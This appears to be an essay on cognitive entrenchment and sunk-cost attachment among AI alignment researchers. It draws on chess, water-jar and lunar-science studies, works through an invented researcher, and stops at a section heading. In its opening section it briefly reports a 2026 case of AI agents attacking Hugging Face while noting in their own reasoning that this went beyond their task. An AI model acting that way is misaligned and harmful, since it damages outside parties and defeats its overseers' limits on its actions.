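# Cognitive entrenchment and sunk investment in a researcher's own agenda

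## What commitment to a research agenda means

Researchers who stay with one approach for many years build up skill in it, a reputation for it and often a fondness for it. Psychologists and management scholars have described three ways this investment can mislead them. In the Einstellung effect (German for "mental set"), a familiar solution that comes to mind first keeps a person from finding a better one. Cognitive entrenchment is a high level of stability in an expert's domain schemas, the organised networks of concepts and relations that the expert uses to interpret problems in a field. Sunk-cost attachment is the tendency to continue because of time, money or reputation already spent, although no future choice can recover any of it.

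Cognitive entrenchment and sunk investment can affect researchers in any science. They are a particular problem in AI alignment because a researcher may work for years without a result that settles whether the approach was sound.

### Why alignment agendas are hard to test

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. A system is misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from what people intend. Großmann's example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but carried on.

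Researchers can study incidents like this, but the systems that worry alignment researchers most would outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody has built one yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic argued that the hard parts still lay ahead. People could usually spot misbehavior in the models of that time by reading what the models wrote, but they lose that check when overseeing a system smarter than themselves. The Hugging Face agents fit Hubinger's easy case in this one respect, since they wrote down what they were doing.

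*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment research with work on making models more capable. A team that wants a more capable model trains it, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team cannot do the same, because it cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. It works instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and small models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the stand-ins imply about the powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues count this, along with choosing between research directions, among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They compare the situation to that of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists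 gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, even though experiments are comparatively easy to run in physics.

The difficulty varies a lot within alignment. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that people can check by experiment or formal proof from the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". The annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists agendas at both ends of the range. It links 44 outputs from that year for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, and six for the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. These counts measure activity, not progress, but they roughly indicate how often each group gets a chance to find out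 that it is wrong.

### Agendas, radical bets and senior researchers

A research agenda is a framework of assumptions, methods and goals that guides a researcher's or a team's work for years. Horta and Santos (2016), in *An instrument to measure individuals' research agenda setting*, describe agendas as reflecting the preferences, strategies, influences and goals behind researchers' decisions. Much of the choice of methods and goals depends on the assumptions. For example, someone who expects an advanced AI system to have one stable goal asks different questions and builds different tools from someone who expects a shifting mixture of goals.

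A radical bet is a research direction with a low chance of success, a large payoff if it works, and a sharp break from current methods. The closest survey measure is the "Discovery" scale, which Horta and Santos developed in *The Multidimensional Research Agendas Inventory—Revised (MDRAI-R)* using answers from over 12,000 researchers. It measures a preference for riskier work that might create a new paradigm. The opposite preference, "Conservative", is for established themes and small steps.

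Low odds make radical projects hard to judge afterwards. Suppose a radical project has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100 units, and a safe one has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 8. The radical project has an expected value of 10 units and the safe one 6.4, so the radical project is the better choice if both need the same resources. It will still fail nine times in ten, so the failure of a radical project is weak evidence that starting it was a mistake.

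A senior researcher is someone with a long record in a field and usually an agenda of their own. Their investment matters here rather than their age, and the two fail to match more often than the word "senior" suggests.

### Age, years in a field and ownership

*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which covers nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946, shows that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on new ideas. But the papers most likely to try newer ideas pair a young first author with a more experienced last author. This suggests that long experience doesn't simply close minds, since an experienced co-author would then be expected to pull a paper back towards old ideas.

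Some of the narrowing attributed to age may be due to reputation. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, an account of a study of 12.5 million scientists, other people push well-known scholars "to return to the work that made them well-known". A famous 35-year-old would face the same pressure, but older scientists are more likely to have a famous result.

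Commitment to an agenda also differs from years in a field, which build expertise whether or not the researcher has a theory to defend. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, proposes that entrenchment varies with a person's task environment and focus of attention as well as with expertise, so people with long experience could still be flexible.

Commitment can mean ownership of an idea. The geologist Chamberlin described this in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* in 1890. As soon as a person offers an original explanation that seems satisfactory, Chamberlin wrote, "affection for his intellectual child springs into existence". The person then unconsciously selects and magnifies the facts that fit and neglects those that do not. On this account, the bias starts with authorship and does not take decades to develop. A doctoral student can be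 strongly attached to a first theory, while a researcher who has spent thirty years applying other people's methods may have no such attachment. Chamberlin offered this as a working scientist's observation, without data.

In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff interviewed more than 40 lunar scientists four times over three years, between Apollo missions, and asked which colleagues were most committed to their pet theories and least likely to shift. Three names came up repeatedly. The interviewees rated these three as markedly or extremely creative, and also as biased and aggressive. Although the missions returned new data over the three years, their peers saw virtually no change in the three scientists' positions on the hypotheses they were known for.

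Mitroff concludes that the great scientists are also the rigid ones, but his ratings only partly support this. Two of the three theorists scored as moderately rigid, and the third scored in the middle of the scale. The experimenter whom the sample thought most typical of the programme had no grand theory to protect, yet he also scored as moderately rigid. The 40 scientists in the sample rated themselves, on average, as markedly flexible. Mitroff chose the three theorists because colleagues had named them as the most committed, so the study shows that such people exist but not how common they are among scientists with their own theories.

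### Attempting a bet and abandoning one

Whether senior researchers are too attached to their ideas can depend on the decision they face, and there are at least two: attempting a radical bet and abandoning one. To attempt a radical bet, a researcher has to notice the direction, judge it worth the risk, and spend time retooling, which means learning new methods before producing results in the new direction. To abandon one, a researcher has to conclude that its prospects have fallen below those of the next best use of their time, and then act on that conclusion.

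The effect of a researcher's attachment to an agenda depends on what the agenda is. When a senior researcher is attached to an established method, the attachment hinders a radical bet that somebody else proposes. When the agenda is itself a radical bet, attachment keeps the researcher going through years in which little works and few people join, and a bet with a one-in-ten chance may not survive without it. Later, the same attachment makes it harder to stop. A stubborn founder can therefore be unusually well placed to attempt a radical bet but badly placed to abandon it, and moving from one such bet to another requires doing both.

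The lunar scientists defended stubbornness themselves. One told Mitroff that without commitment a scientist would lack the drive to continue against very difficult odds. Another said, "You have to ride a horse to the end of the road." Mitroff granted that many of these reasons were rationalisations. Chamberlin also valued the intellectual affections as stimuli and rewards. He proposed that an investigator keep them but spread them, becoming the parent of a whole family of hypotheses and so having no favourite. That works for his example, the origin of the Great Lakes, but it is much harder for an agenda that takes up most of a person's working life.

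### One researcher and three mechanisms

Ines is an invented alignment researcher. Seven years ago she proposed that an advanced AI system will pursue one stable goal, and that mathematics can recover this goal from the system's behaviour. She has published on the idea, written software for it and trained students in it. Now she is studying a language model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The best method would be to compare copies of the model saved at different points in its training and find where the behaviour changed, but Ines sticks with goal recovery.

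Ines may never have thought of the comparison. Her own method came to mind first and gave her half an answer, and from then on she looked only at data that bore on goals. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) studied this pattern, called the Einstellung effect, in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*. They tracked the eye movements of expert chess players and found that the players' attention stayed on information that fitted their first idea, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. Ines could likewise honestly say that she had considered other approaches.

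Perhaps a colleague has shown Ines the comparison, and she took it for goal recovery under another name. She reasons that if the behaviour changed at some point in training, the goal changed there too, so she should recover the goal before and after that point. She treats later problems the same way, which is cognitive entrenchment. Einstellung interferes with the search for a solution to one problem, whereas entrenchment shapes what Ines thinks every problem is about.

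Or she understands the comparison and agrees that it is better, but stays with goal recovery because leaving would mean she had wasted seven years. This is sunk-cost attachment, and more information will not change it. If she responds to bad results by putting in more students and money, psychologists call it escalation of commitment.

Ines's behaviour looks the same in each case, and it would look the same if she were right to continue. The explanations differ in what ought to change her mind.

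| Explanation | Her view of the other method | What should move her | What should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstellung effect | She has not thought of it | Someone shows it to her, or rules out her usual method | A reminder that the seven years are gone |
| Cognitive entrenchment | She reads it as a version of her own | Long work on problems that her concepts do not fit | A single demonstration |
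| Sunk-cost attachment | She rates it above her own | Leaving the decision to someone without her history | More evidence for the other method |
| Well-founded persistence | She can state it fairly and rates it lower, for reasons about the future | Evidence that she named in advance | A reminder that the seven years are gone |

Real cases mix these, and the tests need care. Ines's seven years have also given her skills, software and collaborators that will speed up any future work on goal recovery, and an honest estimate of her prospects should include them. She can therefore advise a new student to work on something else and still consistently stay with the agenda herself. The fair comparison is with a researcher who has her skills and tools but did not help found the agenda. If that person would leave and Ines would not, sunk cost is a likely explanation.

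A researcher's own account of her motives is weak evidence, since the chess players wrongly thought they were searching and the lunar scientists wrongly thought they were flexible. Her public statements can also overstate her commitment. One of Mitroff's interviewees admitted to making public claims that were stronger than their actual beliefs, because nobody listens to neutral ones. A founder who sounds immovable in public may privately see the agenda as one possibility among several.

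Patience is the hardest case to tell from self-deception, because slow feedback makes patience reasonable. Suppose Ines's agenda started out as the earlier bet, with a 10 per cent chance of 100 units. Suppose also that an agenda that is going to work has a one in two chance of giving a clear sign within seven years, and that a doomed one never gives a sign. After seven years without a sign, the chance of success has dropped to about 5 per cent. The agenda is now worth about 5 units, against 6.4 for the safe project, so she should stop. If a workable agenda has only a one in five chance of giving a sign that early, the chance of success drops only to about 8 per cent, and she should go on. Her decision depends on which figure is right, but nobody can look it up for an alignment agenda, and Ines, who has to estimate it, has the most to lose from the answer. An estimate she wrote down in the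 first year deserves much more trust than one she makes in the seventh.

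## Checking whether a familiar method hides a better one

Asking Ines isn't enough to establish whether she has missed a better method. Psychologists test for this more precisely by setting a problem whose best solution they already know, removing the familiar solution, and seeing whether people find the better one.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to work out how to measure an amount of water with three unmarked jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one problem in which jar A held 21 units, jar B held 127, jar C held 3, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C. Luchins gave people several more problems that the same formula solves, and they soon solved them quickly.

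Luchins next gave participants jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 gets there in one step. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80 per cent of participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method solves. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) gives an example of this kind, with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The formula gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, while 14 − 8 gives 6. On Luchins's own problem, 64 per cent of the participants who had practised the formula failed, compared with 5 per cent of a control group who had not.

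Missing the short cut on the 20-unit problem is a minor mistake. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised person gets the answer from the long formula in seconds and would probably lose time looking for something quicker. Giving up on a problem that nearly everyone else can solve is a more serious failure, so the gap between 64 and 5 per cent is better evidence of blindness.

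Luchins also claimed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem, but offered no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. The next two problems could be solved by either method, and 76 per cent of the students with no practice used the short method on both. Nobody did after ten practice problems, and 7 per cent did after forty. On the problem that only the short method solves, 95 per cent of the students with no practice succeeded, compared with 43 per cent of those who had done forty practice problems.

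But the harm was smaller than in Luchins's experiment. Every student who had five practice problems, about as many as Luchins used, solved the last problem. Each group had only about thirteen students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the size of the effect seems to vary a lot between samples.

### The familiar checkmate

Someone who repeats one formula forty times learns only that formula. A chess master also learns many alternatives through practice, so that practice may have a different effect. Another advantage of chess is that it has numerical skill ratings. The average rating is 1500, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely players spread around the average, is 200 points.

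Bilalić and colleagues showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. White could win in five moves with the smothered mate, a sequence players learn early, or in three moves with a less familiar one. Only the strong players who missed the three-move win then saw a control position, in which the researchers had moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate was impossible but the three-move win still worked. Weaker players saw just the control position.

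| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not shown | 0% |

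All 23 strong players who missed the short win found it once the bishop had moved, so they already had the necessary knowledge. Every player spotted the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds.

In the table, International Masters found the win about as often when the smothered mate was possible as Class A players did when it wasn't (50 against 63 per cent). By the same comparison, Masters matched Class B players (18 against 13 per cent), and Candidate Masters matched Class C players, none of whom found the win. At each level the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player hardly ever loses a game.

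The smothered mate is memorable, so the researchers repeated the test with four ordinary positions and asked players for the best move. Grand Masters and International Masters, grouped together, found it 92 per cent of the time, Masters 69 per cent and Candidate Masters 35 per cent. Class A, B and C players scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent on the control versions. The drop in performance was again about three standard deviations.

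### Whether more expertise means more blindness

In both experiments, stronger players were more likely to find the better solution despite the familiar one. All six Grand Masters found the three-move win. On the four ordinary positions, the top group saw the best move immediately half the time. Nobody saw it immediately on one of the four. On the other three, members of the top group who missed it at first still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. This is strong evidence against the idea that expertise itself makes people miss better solutions. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise.

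The results also support a less comforting reading. The familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations at every level where the researchers could measure the loss. On this reading, International Masters did better than Candidate Masters because they could lose that much and still solve the problem, and they would presumably start failing on harder ones. In one of the four ordinary positions, a quarter of the top group missed the best move, even though the familiar move there loses the game by force. Researchers at the front of a field mostly work on problems at the limit of their ability, where they have no skill to spare.

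The study also compared different players at one time instead of following the same players as they improved, so players who were flexible from the start may be the ones who become Grand Masters.

Another experiment is closer to research. Twelve chess players who specialized in a particular opening first saw a position where a standard plan works. In the next position, one piece stood on a different square, so the plan failed, and all twelve correctly rejected it. In the last position, that piece was still on the bad square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and the seven other players all failed. Most of them mentioned the right plan and dismissed it. A research group can make the same mistake when it rightly drops an approach because a tool is too weak, then still treats the approach as refuted years later, after the tool has improved.

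### Where the players were looking

Think-aloud reports could not explain why good players missed a win they knew how to find, so Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of Candidate Masters. None of the players who saw the original position found the three-move win, while all of those who saw only the control position did. As the unsuccessful players searched for a shorter win, they looked mostly at the squares that matter for the smothered mate. When the researchers told them afterwards what they had missed, one refused to believe it was the same problem, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

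Other experts are no better at judging this. Twelve strong chess players looked at both solutions and predicted that 74 per cent of Masters and 59 per cent of Candidate Masters would find the short one. In fact, 18 per cent of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found it. A colleague who says that somebody in the field would have noticed a better method is making the same kind of guess.

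The pattern also appears in water-jar problems. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, an article on attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder that reviews this work, people who never change method keep attending to the parts of the standard solution. They keep starting with the wrong jar even while they search for an alternative.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied what happens when the familiar idea is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices (unrated club players) on four positions. In one, the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 players in each group chose it. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder, which no expert and few novices chose. The experts and novices who chose the good move kept looking at its part of the board until the end,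 while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In the blunder positions, both groups looked away from the familiar move.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when a familiar move is a blunder, the player sees that it fails and has a reason to look for another, while a fairly good move makes the problem seem solved. They used only one position where the familiar move was good, and every player saw it before the three positions where it was a blunder, so the difference could partly come from that position or from the order. The player also has to notice that the familiar move fails. In the earlier experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, a third of the Masters missed the best move in the position where the familiar move loses by force.

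They also caution that eye movements can be misread. Some players who had found the best move kept looking back at the familiar corner to work out how that move would affect the pieces there, so time spent looking at an old idea does not always show that a person is stuck on it.

### What carries over to research

The finding most likely to carry over to research is that having a fairly good answer suppresses the search for a better one. Research methods seldom fail as plainly as a chess blunder. A method that explains part of what a model does keeps producing useful results, which encourages people to stay with it. Sparse autoencoders may have had this effect on some teams that study models' internals. The problem is worse in alignment, where feedback is slow and a weak method can look adequate for years.

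The percentages don't carry over to research. The chess players spent minutes at most on each position, and the experimenters knew the best answer. The instructions told the players to look for the shortest win, so they also knew a shorter one might exist. An open research question may have no better method, so a researcher who searches and finds none may be right that none exists. Researchers also have years in which rivals can point out what they have missed. This probably frees some of them from their first idea, though students and reviewers who learned the same method will tend to look in the same places.

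Grand Masters may owe their flexibility to conditions that alignment researchers lack. They have played thousands of games, each with a clear result, and learned many competing ideas in detail. Twenty years on one agenda might be more like solving forty water-jar problems that all have the same solution. The chess players also had no stake in the smothered mate, since none of them had invented it or built a career on it.

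### The forbidden-method test

The control position suggests a test that a researcher can run on a real project. The test takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's own account of how open-minded they are.

1. Write down the problem without naming the method, and state what a solution would have to achieve. Ines would write "explain why this model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere", not "find the model's goal".
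2. Forbid the familiar method for a fixed period, say two weeks, and produce the best plan that does without it.
3. Give the same page to a skilled person who doesn't use the method, and don't tell them how you would go about it.
4. Compare the resulting plans with the familiar method, using the requirements from step 1.

The laboratory evidence for forbidding the familiar method is good in chess and mixed elsewhere. All the strong chess players who had missed the better solution found it once the familiar one was no longer possible. In Crooks and McNeil's water-jar study, more than half of the students who had done forty practice problems failed a problem that their formula could not solve. Nobody had told them that the formula would fail, however, and an explicit ban might have helped them. After that problem, the share of students using the short method on both of the next two problems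 rose from 29 to 54 per cent, so nearly half still didn't use it consistently when the old formula worked again. Unpractised students improved as well, so some of the gain came from experience with the task. The benefit of a short ban may fade soon after it ends.

The evidence for asking an outsider is stronger. Luchins's control group, which had never learned the formula, failed the last problem 5 per cent of the time. In chess, experts who went straight to the control position solved it in 37 seconds on average, while comparable experts who had first worked on the original, nearly identical position took 78 seconds. The first idea kept distracting them after it no longer worked. A researcher should therefore try the ban before starting a project, if possible, and ask the outsider without first describing the usual approach.

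The outsider has to be skilled, though. One of the eight Class B players and none of the eight Class C players solved the control position. Ines needs someone who could do alignment research at her level but doesn't use goal recovery. She learns very little if a newcomer finds nothing.

Warnings are a weaker remedy. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers, and over half of them then used the short method. But Shulman reports that other attempts to prevent the effect mostly failed, including one in which Luchins gave people real jars and fluid. People also stuck to the old method more under pressure, whether they had less time to reflect or the experimenter had threatened their self-esteem. A lab director who presents the exercise as a review of whether Ines's agenda deserves its funding will probably get a worse answer than one who presents it as routine.

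A 2026 case from mathematics resembles the outsider version. Liam Price, an amateur, solved an old Paul Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. A news article in Nature reported that the model's strategy surprised specialists. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that those who had tried the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

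One success doesn't show how often this works. Many people give Erdős problems to chatbots, and the failures are rarely reported. Tao also made his diagnosis after the fact, and a language model trained on the mathematical literature has been exposed to the usual methods, unlike Luchins's control group. Still, sending a model a bare problem statement takes almost no effort, and anyone using the test can add that to step 3.

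The human version also takes little time compared with a research agenda. If the exercise takes two weeks and a better method would save a year, the exercise saves time on average as long as it has more than about a 4 per cent chance of finding such a method. Nobody knows the true chance for alignment research, but 4 per cent is a low threshold for a project that nobody has checked in this way before.

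If Ines thinks of comparing saved copies of the model when goal recovery is forbidden, and sees at once that this is better, the familiar method had been hiding it. If she keeps describing the comparison as another way of doing goal recovery, she is closer to what Dane calls entrenchment, and forbidding the method by name won't help much. If neither she nor a strong outsider finds anything better, she has only a weak reason to continue with goal recovery, because two people with two weeks each can miss a good idea.

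## Judging whether expertise has become rigid

The main account of how an expert's concepts harden, as Ines's may have done, is Erik Dane's 2010 theory of cognitive entrenchment.

### Dane's argument

*Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) summarises the start of Dane's argument. As a novice becomes an expert, their domain schema grows larger, more detailed and more accurate, and its parts become more connected. The expert then uses the schema constantly, and the repetition makes it stable.

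A large, accurate schema makes someone an expert, and on Dane's account the trouble comes when it stops changing. The connections between ideas in the schema probably contribute, since an expert who gives up one idea has to rework everything that depends on it. If Ines dropped the assumption that a model has one stable goal, she would also have to rethink her software and most of her published results. A first-year student could drop it more easily, having little work that depends on it.

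Dane names three drawbacks of this stability. Experts who have settled on a best way to solve a problem stop looking for others. They adapt poorly, applying old rules after the rules have changed. The ideas they generate stay close to what their schemas already contain.

Dane also proposes two conditions that make a schema less rigid. One is a changing task environment, in which the expert keeps meeting cases that the schema doesn't fit. The other is attention to matters outside the domain, which presumably gives the expert other concepts and breaks from using the usual ones.

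This is theory, and Dane reports no experiment of his own. Trinh noted in 2019 that nobody had yet tested the two conditions or measured entrenchment in an organisation. Its support comes from older experiments on what experts do when their knowledge no longer fits the task.

### Experts under changed rules

In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes in the game's structure, while the novices had more trouble when its look changed. In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) gives a new bidding procedure as the change that the experts found harder. The experts still beat the novices at the altered game.

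So experts were still the better choice for the altered game, but those who predicted their results from their old records would have been too optimistic. A senior researcher moving to a new direction may likewise still be ahead of a newcomer, but by less than the researcher expects.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge makes a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. That is a fair point about bridge, but it works less well against a study of tax accountants that Wiley and Trinh both describe. Experienced practitioners and beginning students read about a new law that disqualified certain standard deductions, and the practitioners were less likely to apply it correctly. Coping with new tax law is part of a tax accountant's job, so this looks like rigidity inside the domain.

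### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, gave 24 students puzzles in which they had to find a word that forms a familiar phrase with each of three given words. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles could mislead students by suggesting a baseball term. "Plate" and "broken" suggest "home" to anyone who thinks of home plate, and "home" is right if the third word is "rest". If the third word is "shot", the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so students had several seconds to become fixed on the baseball answer before the last word ruled it out.

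Wiley divided the students by their scores on a 45-question baseball test. Both groups solved half of the puzzles that had no baseball in them. On the trap puzzles, the students who knew less baseball succeeded in 24 of 60 attempts (40 per cent), and those who knew more succeeded in 9 of 60 (15 per cent). Knowing more baseball didn't help even when the baseball answer was correct (38 per cent against 40).

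In a second experiment with 40 volunteers, Wiley first showed half of them wrong answers in a task presented as a memory test. This lowered the less knowledgeable group's score on the trap problems from 46 to 32 per cent. It did not significantly lower the score of the knowledgeable group, which was 27 per cent without the wrong answers. Baseball knowledge seems to have already misled that group in the way the wrong answers misled the less knowledgeable one.

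Everyone tried the puzzles twice, half of them after a ten-minute break. The less knowledgeable participants improved more after the break, and the knowledgeable ones improved more by going straight on. Wiley's explanation is that an expert's wrong idea comes back each time the expert reopens the problem, so experts should keep working. The data don't fit this very well. The break reduced the knowledgeable group's improvement more on the puzzles without baseball, where baseball knowledge could not have suggested a wrong idea. Each combination of conditions also had only about five people, so the result is too weak a basis for deciding whether to take a sabbatical.

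The upper group in the first baseball experiment were fans more than experts. A score of 15 out of 45 on the knowledge test put a student in that group, and the highest score was 32. The puzzles weren't about baseball, and Wiley says that the study did not test experts on problems within their own domain. It does show that knowledge can supply a wrong answer when a problem merely resembles the familiar kind. In the same way, "behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere" may suggest a hidden goal to Ines as quickly as "plate" suggests "home" to a baseball fan.

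### Why some experts are more flexible than others

Experts with similar training differ a good deal in flexibility, and Trinh examined whether reputation explains why. People who are seen as experts are under pressure to look competent, so they may stick to what they already do well. Trinh surveyed staff at a large American health services organisation and asked their colleagues to rate them, which gave usable data on 57 people.

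Trinh measured flexibility partly through a test in which people ranked four ways of responding to each of eight situations. Someone who ranks them the same way every time scores low. Staff who rated their own expertise higher scored lower on this test, yet they also rated themselves as more adaptable. Colleagues' ratings did not resolve this conflict, because they barely correlated with the self-ratings (0.10 for expertise, 0.06 for adaptability and zero for humility).

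Trinh concludes that humility is what keeps experts flexible. I'd put little weight on that.

The effect appeared in five of twelve analyses, none of which used the ranking test. Four of the five relied on colleagues' ratings of adaptability, which correlated at 0.91 with the same colleagues' ratings of humility, so colleagues probably based both ratings on one general impression of each person. The disagreement among the measures suggests that neither a researcher's own view of their flexibility nor a colleague's impression is a good way to judge it.

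In *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2021) draw on a laboratory study of expert decision makers and define cognitive flexibility as knowing when to rely on habit and when to explore. They argue that flexible managers take in viewpoints that differ from their own and can switch from fast, habitual decisions to slower ones. On this definition, a researcher who changes direction every year isn't flexible either. But the study compares decision makers and doesn't show whether Dane's two conditions produce the differences between them.

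Evidence from companies is thinner. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* describes a 2016 study in which boards with many experts were more likely to damage a company's chance of success. John Almandoz, who co-wrote the study, suggested cognitive entrenchment as an explanation, but directors who defer too readily to one another could produce the same result.

### The case for more expertise

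Research on how people acquire expertise gives reasons to expect experts to be flexible. Bilalić and colleagues describe experts as having stored many patterns, each linked to possible actions, and learning to distinguish similar patterns more and more finely. Experts therefore have more alternatives and notice the small details that make the usual response wrong. They can also work out the consequences of that response more precisely, so they see sooner that it will fail. Experienced typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of spotting an error, even though typing is a highly automatic skill.

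Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, defend stability because a settled schema saves mental effort, so a person may stay with a familiar approach because it is efficient. Their article is also conceptual, with no new data. It discusses the football manager José Mourinho, whom commentators called entrenched after his results declined. Declining results alone don't show whether a manager has become rigid or his rivals have improved.

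| Result | Stable schemas make experts rigid | Expertise adds alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Tax practitioners misapplied a new law that students applied correctly | Explains it | Has no ready explanation |
| Deep rule changes troubled bridge experts more than novices | Explains it | Treats the altered game as a new domain |
| Bridge experts still won the altered game | Allows it, but doesn't predict it | Explains it |
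| Baseball knowledge misled people on word puzzles | Explains it | Treats the puzzles as outside the domain |
| Grand Masters found the better chess move | Needs the changing-environment condition | Explains it |

Dane could answer the chess result by saying that the environment keeps changing because every game brings new positions. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the rules of chess never change. Both descriptions are true, and this is a weakness in the theory, because it can explain either flexible or rigid experts unless someone rates how much the environment changes before looking at the experts.

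Still, the results fit together fairly well if expertise helps people handle new positions but hinders them when the rules change. For Ines, a larger model that hides its goal more skilfully would be like a new position. A model whose aims shift from one setting to another, with no stable goal underneath, would be like a change in the rules, and her seven years of experience could slow her down.

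### Evidence on scientists

Direct evidence on scientists is scarce. *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge* (2022) suggests that scientists may struggle to be creative in fields whose core concepts have long stayed the same. This matches Dane's condition about the environment, but the paper's evidence for it comes from results on laboratory puzzles, such as Karl Duncker's 1945 finding that people have trouble seeing a matchbox as a candle stand.

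Mitroff's three committed lunar theorists come closest to a direct test. They barely changed their views while the Apollo missions kept bringing new data, so a changing environment isn't always enough to keep experts flexible. However, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a paper on the deep learning revolution, concludes from earlier cases that established experts can change direction under the right conditions.

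New data may fail to loosen a schema because the old approach can still accommodate it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points to "lead users", whose needs are so extreme that existing products have already failed them and they have to build alternatives from scratch. They could not reinterpret the failure as a success.

### A checklist for alignment researchers

AI models change every few months, so Dane's theory implies that alignment researchers who work on them should have looser schemas than people in slower fields. Researchers whose theories make no contact with current models don't face the same pressure to revise their thinking. Both of these claims and the checklist below are inferences from an untested theory. The checklist requires records because Trinh's ratings agreed so poorly.

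1. **What could the next model contradict?** Ask the researcher to write down a prediction that the agenda makes about it. Suppose a new model arrives every four months, which makes 21 over Ines's seven years. If her assumptions are wrong and each model has a one in five chance of exposing the error, the chance that all 21 miss it is about 1 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because successive models resemble each other. If she makes no predictions, 21 models put no more pressure on her schema than none.
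2. **What changed after the last surprise?** Look for a dated result that the researcher didn't expect, then for what they revised. An expert who adjusts a setting after every surprise and never touches an assumption may be entrenched. One surprise seldom justifies more than an adjustment, so look at several.
3. **How much time went to problems that the agenda did not choose?** Reading about other fields is weak evidence. Three months on someone else's project, using that person's concepts, is better.
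4. **Would a rival accept the researcher's summary of the rival approach?** Ines should describe the comparison of saved model copies in writing, and someone who uses that method should mark what she got wrong. If her description mentions goals throughout, she is still translating.
5. **Who are the collaborators?** *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) treats a scientist's ability to enter new areas as depending on the expertise of their network as well as their own. A founder whose collaborators are all former students has less of this to draw on.

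A theoretical agenda will usually do badly on the question about the next model, but that alone doesn't make its founder rigid or the theory wrong. It means that a changing environment does little to keep the founder from becoming rigid, so time on other people's problems and contact with rivals matter more.

Constant contact with models may not improve a researcher's judgment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. They also warn against judging experts by the quality of their reasoning, since an astrologer's reasoning can be consistent and eloquent but have no link to performance. If each new model behaves differently for reasons nobody understands, a researcher may revise their views every few months without getting closer to the truth. The record of predictions helps here too, because a researcher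 who is learning should get more of them right over time.

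## Separating past investment from future prospects

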